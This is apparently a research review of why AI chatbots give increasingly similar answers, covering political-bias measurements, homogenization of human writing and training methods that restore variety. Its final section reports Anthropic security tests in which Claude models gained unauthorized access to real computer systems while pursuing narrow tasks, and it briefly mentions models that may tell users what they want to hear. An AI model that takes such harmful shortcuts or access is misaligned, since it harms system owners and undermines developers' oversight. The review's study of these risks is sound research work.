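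Anthropic measured even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposing sides, and a model scored well if it helped both equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that Llama 4's score changed the most when GPT-5 graded instead. Some models ran with their companies' standing instructions and others without, which can affect the results.

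The scores show that a model can lean in one direction on a survey and still help both sides. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost the same score, although Grok's opinions are among the most distinctive. But how even-handed a model appears depends on what the test measures. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* reports that no frontier model did well on a test of whether tone and depth stayed consistent between left- and right-coded topics.

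If more companies train their chatbots toward neutrality, the chatbots will become more alike on contested questions. Their answers would also differ from the public's, since many people take sides. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people preferred more neutral answers, so users may welcome this kind of convergence.

### Good evidence, good manners and contested questions

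Users should want models to agree on some things. If the evidence shows that vaccines are safe, accurate models will all give that answer, which may look left-leaning where right-leaning voters are more skeptical. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes the same argument about climate change and tariffs. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that models trained to be truthful also tended to lean left. Training with no political aim can therefore produce a political lean.

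Ordinary decency explains other cases. Of IssueBench's 212 issues, 25 concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and no company wants a chatbot that is neutral about domestic violence. But GPT-4o mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 issues, so it took a side on at least 86 of the 187 issues outside that group.

Evidence and manners can't easily explain why models are neutral on some disputes and not others. GPT-4o mini was almost always neutral about the ethics of abortion but consistently favored gender-inclusive language, though Americans disagree about both. Same-sex marriage is also mainly a question of values. For every model, the share of texts in favor exceeded the share against by more than 90 percentage points, while Republican voters leaned against it. Even if the models are right about all of these questions, something other than the facts must explain why they agree.

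### Where the opinions come from

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. This correlation could have other causes, so Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the influence of web text by giving an open model further pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state. Its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more positive.

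The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text written before 1931. Its answers described God as extremely important and the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". *The Hidden Bias* (2025) likewise attributes the left-leaning scores of all the models it tested to shared web text, but it inferred this from their similarity, which could have other causes.

Written policies have the clearest effect on particular subjects. A company can decide how its model should treat Taiwan, and the model's answer will then differ from a competitor's even if both models learned from the same pages. Policies could also lead models to agree. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because of a general instruction such as OpenAI's to "encourage fairness and kindness", without anyone having chosen a position on marriage.

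There is less evidence about raters. Jo cites Santurkar and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuned models skew left. This suggests that training after the base model matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of raters' politics from that of written guidelines or example answers. Raters who prefer neutral answers would push models toward the center. Törnberg and Schimmel think raters may instead reward agreement with the user, which could make a model express different politics to different users.

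Either distillation from American chatbots or the large share of English on the web could explain American values in Chinese models. Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey considered the death penalty very justifiable, and the Democrats in IssueBench were divided, yet Qwen opposed it about as consistently as the American models did. Neither public's average opinion explains Qwen's position. Qwen could have learned it from a chatbot, or from web text in which opponents of the death penalty write more than its supporters. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether Qwen's base model already opposed the death penalty.

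### Training a model to match the public

If a model's opinions are too narrow, a developer can train it on the full spread of people's answers. Jo did this with a small instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B, using the OpinionQA questions. For each question, the training target was the percentage of people who chose each option, so training penalized the model for putting all its probability on the most popular option.

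| Method | Average normalized distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, on questions seen in training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, on unseen questions | 0.13 |

Changing the temperature, like sharpening, does not change the ranking of the options. Even the best temperature for each question, which can only be found by already knowing the public's answers, removed only half of the distance from those answers. The rest must partly reflect a wrong ranking of the options. In such a small model, the wrong ranking may have less to do with politics than with poor understanding or a habit of picking certain letters.

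Fine-tuning came almost as close on questions the model had never seen. Whether the benefit carried over from one topic to another depended on how closely the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are.

Matching people was much harder when the model had to generate its own answers. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which come with the answers of 100 people, and measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution of answers equal to the human one. On unseen questions, fine-tuning reduced this distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67. None of the original model's answers matched any human answer on about 30 percent of the questions, and fine-tuning reduced this to 20 percent. The fine-tuned model could still do unrelated tasks, but it lost some of its creative ability.

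A developer also has to choose whose opinions to copy. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B toward the preferences of a citizen assembly instead of a national survey, and report that this reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it hadn't seen in training. This gives the model deliberately chosen values but doesn't make its answers as varied as the public's, because an assembly's preferences can be as fixed as the ones they replace.

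## How far models have moved from people, and whether it can be undone

A model can differ from people by giving a narrower range of the answers they give, or by giving answers they wouldn't. Comparisons with people mostly show a narrower range. In Parikh's census, the models' top answers were about twice as dominant as the students', but almost all of the models' favorites also appeared among the students' answers. Answers that people wouldn't give turn up mainly in small details, such as goblins in explanations of software and characters called Elias.

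A developer can restore lost answers by raising their probability, because the model can still produce them. Correcting a model's overuse of the name Elias is harder, because the developer also has to know which names people would have chosen. Both repairs need human writing as a reference, and writing done without chatbots is becoming harder to find as more people use them.

### Human writing is changing too

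Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. In one part of the study, they had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, then measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from one text to another.

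| Model and instruction | Change in variance, stories | Change in variance, abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −16% | −21% |
| Gemini Pro, correct the grammar | −24% | −18% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −31% | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, correct the grammar | −25% | −21% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −50% | −29% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct the grammar | −24% | +23% |

The paper's main figure, a 21 to 50 percent fall in variation, fits most of these results, but Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts more varied. The rewrites changed the meaning little, at least as measured by embedding similarity, which was above 0.95 for 87 percent of them.

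The researchers compared the same texts before and after editing, so this experiment shows that rewriting itself causes the loss. It probably overstates the loss in practice, because one model rewrote every text in a group with the same instruction, while real writers use different chatbots and keep some of their own sentences. The three models tested are also old.

Rewriting also skewed classifiers' guesses about who wrote the texts. Sourati and colleagues trained the classifiers to guess authors' traits from unedited writing, then applied them to the rewrites. The average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. The new errors leaned toward labeling authors as older, male and Democratic, even when the real author was a Republican. Because the classifiers were trained only on unedited text,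 these results don't show whether the clues to an author's identity disappeared or only changed form. Retraining the classifiers on edited text would test this.

The same team looked for changes in published writing since 2018, but the evidence there is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of the writing became more uniform in Reddit stories, research abstracts and local news from the website Patch. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a sharp drop in variation when ChatGPT appeared, but the drop was statistically significant only in the Patch articles. The abstracts had already been growing more uniform for years, and did so faster after the release.

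Sourati and colleagues also tested whether adding the amount of AI-written text to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit test is fragile because it used 20 months of lagged values with only 83 months of data. This kind of test also can't rule out the effect of some other change at around the same time.

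Words that chatbots overuse have become more common in the news in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021, up to 100,000 per language, and compared its continuations with the original endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the original endings. Verbs with the same meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

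Juzek then tracked how often published news used the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1 percent. Words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5 percent less common. For the top 50 overused words, the average increase was 9.9 percent.

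Juzek makes no strong causal claim. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sources changed over the years. The changing mix of sources may explain why use of the words fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese, but it could equally have produced some of the increases.

Even a real increase in a word's frequency needn't mean that journalists write differently. If a word is 100 times as common in chatbot text as in human text, having one article in every 400 written by a chatbot raises the word's overall frequency by about 25 percent, roughly the increase Juzek found in English.

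Studies of people who create things with AI give more direct evidence of its effect on people. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 such studies and found that AI use made people's work slightly more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI group would exceed one from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) had estimated a much larger loss of variety, 0.863 standard deviations, but from only six measurements.

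The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transportation as an example. The analysis also found a small effect in essays and artworks published outside the laboratory, and signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. Only a few studies support either finding.

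When everyone in an experiment uses the same chatbot, the chatbot's repetition is enough to make their work similar, even if other companies' chatbots would have suggested different things. More varied suggestions can prevent this. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, ten AI personas wrote 300 story plots, and people who could use these plots still wrote varied stories.

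These changes make it harder to measure later how far models are from people. Suppose people compare time to a river in half of their metaphors for time, and chatbots do so in 90 percent of theirs. If people pick up the habit and reach 70 percent, the gap halves without any change in the chatbots. Human answers collected before 2022, such as the students' lists, avoid this problem but get more out of date every year.

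### Fine-tuning on human answers

The most direct remedy is to train a model on answers from the people it should resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this on four models of two to four billion parameters. It measures how often two of a model's answers to the same question would match, divided by the rate for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do.

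The models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as a member of a given demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated answers at a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model came within 10 percent of the human rate on every survey.

Training on human examples can also remove variety when a model has too much. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structural variety of the models' programs with that of programs people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and two Gemma models were less varied, with ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning brought all four ratios closer to 1.

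Too little data can make things worse. The smallest Qwen model began close to the human rate on the surveys, but after training on a small number of answers to one of them, its ratio rose to 2.22. The researchers explain such results with a formula. Let p be the human distribution and b the average error of models fitted to different samples of human answers. Then

average match rate − human match rate = variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

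The variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one another. The variance and ‖b‖² can't be negative, so both push toward repetition. The last term can increase or reduce repetition, depending on whether the models' errors favor answers that are already common among people.

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so two people give the same answer half of the time. Half of the fitted models learn a 70/30 split and the other half learn 30/70. Their probabilities are exactly right on average, so b is zero, but two answers from the same model match 58 percent of the time. A noisy copy of a distribution tends to be more repetitive than the original, and more data reduces the noise.

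The researchers also proved a limit on the error:

|model's match rate − human match rate| ≤ √KL(people‖model)

The match rate is an average over pairs of answers, so the model's rate can differ from the human one by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Two independent answers have twice the KL divergence of one, so the match rates differ by at most the square root of the divergence for single answers. A divergence of 0.01 (in natural logarithms) therefore guarantees a match rate within ten percentage points of the human one.

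A model can have the same match rate as people and still favor the wrong answer, as when the shares of oak and willow are reversed, so the guarantee holds in only one direction. Only comparing the answers themselves would reveal the difference.

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety from OLMo's answers, but here the same kind of training restored it. The difference was in the examples, which came from a few chatbots in the first case and from thousands of people in the second.

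It's less clear how well the remedy would work in ordinary conversation. Choosing from a survey's listed options is much easier than writing an answer, and Jo's fine-tuned model still did poorly when it had to produce its own answers to *Family Feud* questions. A developer would need many people's answers to the same open-ended requests, written without a chatbot's help, and researchers have had trouble collecting these.

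### What later training and settings can change

Further training can also make a model's answers more varied, as it did for DeepSeek V3.2. Its replies to the census differed from the most common chatbot answer 55 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for its ancestor V3-0324. About 8 percent of V3.2's answers were unique to it, compared with almost none of V3-0324's. The difference remained when Parikh ran both models on the same hosting service for some of the prompts, so hosting doesn't explain it.

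It's not clear that this brought V3.2 closer to people. It named Esperanto and Swahili as languages and the Charleston as a dance, which few people would think of first. Surprisal measures how much a model's answers differ from those of other chatbots, so a model can raise its score either by returning to ordinary human answers or by giving odd ones. Nothing published suggests that DeepSeek was aiming for variety.

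Users can sometimes make a model's answers less conventional by turning off step-by-step reasoning. This worked for 22 of the 25 census models that allow it. On average, a typical answer became about a third less common among the other models' answers. Perhaps reasoning leads models to the safest example, though nobody has tested this.

The result can be consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that skipping the reasoning step restored little variety on most tasks. They measured how varied a model's answers are, while this result concerns how conventional they are. For example, if a model always says "maple" without reasoning and always says "oak" with it, reasoning has made its answers more conventional but no more repetitive.

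Temperature is a less dependable setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make answers nearly identical, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Users who request a higher temperature from those models may well get no extra variety either. Where the setting works, it can only be raised so far. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett got nonsensical sentences when they tried to make chatbots' text more random. Asking for several answers with their probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, avoids both problems.

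### Rewarding variety, and what it costs

A developer can also train for variety directly. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small model that completes multi-step tasks, including solving puzzles and shopping in a simulated online store. Ordinary preference optimization compares a success with a failure, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping several ways of succeeding.

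Ko and colleagues took a successful attempt, went back to a point partway through and had a larger model suggest different next steps. The larger model then completed each alternative to test whether it worked. If several did, training aimed to keep all of them likely. The training target was the starting model's probabilities for the successful options, each raised to the power of one half and then rescaled to sum to one.

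This is the reverse of sharpening, which uses a power above one. In the earlier tree example, it would turn shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent into about 33, 28, 23 and 16 percent. The most common answer would still be first, but by a smaller margin.

The table gives averages over three sets of tasks. The last column is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

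| Training method | Attempts that succeeded | Successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO, with a higher temperature when used | 67% | 0.39 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for variety (DivProb) | 69% | 0.33 |
| DPO that allows ties (TieDPO-Dav) | 60% | 0.31 |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO solved slightly more tasks than fine-tuning alone, but with less variety. The version of DPO that allows ties solved fewer tasks than standard DPO and was no more varied. Raising the temperature lowered DPO's success rate by only one percentage point, so the simplest remedy did quite well here, although the new method solved many more tasks.

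Pushing harder for variety lowered performance on one set of tasks, where a target that made every successful option equally likely reduced the success rate from 92 to 87 percent. It also produced fewer successful strategies, because failed attempts don't count toward that total.

Training for variety also had a practical benefit. When the researchers replaced one step of a successful attempt with a different one, the model trained for variety recovered 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the model trained with DPO.

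These tasks suit the method unusually well, because a program can restart them from any point and check the result. A program can't check a metaphor about time in the same way, so a developer who rewards unusual metaphors needs a judge to decide which are good, and that judge may rate familiar ones higher. The alternatives also came from a single larger model, so the small model could learn only the variety that the larger model had.

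### From similar answers to dangerous goals

The most worrying interpretation of convergence is that chatbots' shared habits are an early sign of optimization that could also give them harmful goals. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Training narrows chatbots' answers.
2. The narrowing accumulates over rounds of training and generations of models.
3. The results depart from what people would endorse.
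4. The same process would bend a model's goals as it bends its style.

Comparisons with people and across the training stages of open models both give strong evidence of narrowing. The best objection is that losing some of the variety is an improvement, as when OLMo stopped making programming mistakes. The Qwen models that wrote more varied programs than people didn't need more variety either. This objection is weaker for stories and metaphors, where many answers are equally good.

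The claim that narrowing accumulates has good theoretical support, since small preferences compound when each round of training starts from the result of the last. OpenAI's goblins show that a habit can persist after the setting that produced it is gone. Small open models have also become more repetitive from one year to the next, but heavier optimization within each generation could explain that without any inheritance from earlier models. OLMo lost most of its variety in a single stage, and DeepSeek V3.2 shows that a later round can increase variety. Accumulation is clearly possible, but nobody has shown that it is the usual cause of narrowing.

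People may endorse results they would not have written themselves. Someone who would never think of a lighthouse keeper may still enjoy the story. The best support for the third claim is that optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse by the judges' own standards, and that users complain about verbal tics. However, de Rooij and Biskjaer stress that AI use can improve an individual's work while making it more like everyone else's. Each user may be happy with a river metaphor and still dislike that millions of others get the same one. That sameness harms the public, but it doesn't mean the chatbot is pursuing something its users reject.

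The step from style to goals has the least evidence, though some recent misbehavior does look like over-optimization. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that does harm to finish a task puts the measured result ahead of what its developers wanted, much as a chatbot might use "goblin" because the word scores well.

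The resemblance doesn't show a common cause, however. If training produced that willingness, the most likely source is rewards for completing tasks, and reinforcement learning of that kind did little to reduce the variety in the open models' conversation. A developer could remove every verbal tic and leave the pressure to finish tasks unchanged. Models have also converged in style so far without obviously bad goals becoming widespread. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

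Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This remark can support either side. If the effects of character training stay that narrow, a reward for pleasant metaphors may never affect a model's goals. But the training meant to keep those goals safe could be just as narrow, which would leave them exposed to other pressures.

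How widely training changes a model's behavior seems to depend on what the training teaches. In experiments published in May 2026, Anthropic trained models to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests. The models then did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, improved behavior more widely, as did training on stories about AIs acting admirably. Nobody knows whether the effects of rewarding a style stay narrow, as with the dilemmas, or spread, as with the documents and stories.

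Researchers could test whether a chatbot's style warns of harmful behavior by training copies of one model with different amounts of a reward that concerns only style. They would then give every copy tasks in which a harmful shortcut leads to success. If the copies with the strongest verbal tics also took the most shortcuts, style would be a useful warning sign. If only rewards for finishing tasks led to more shortcuts, style would be very weak evidence of a chatbot's goals.
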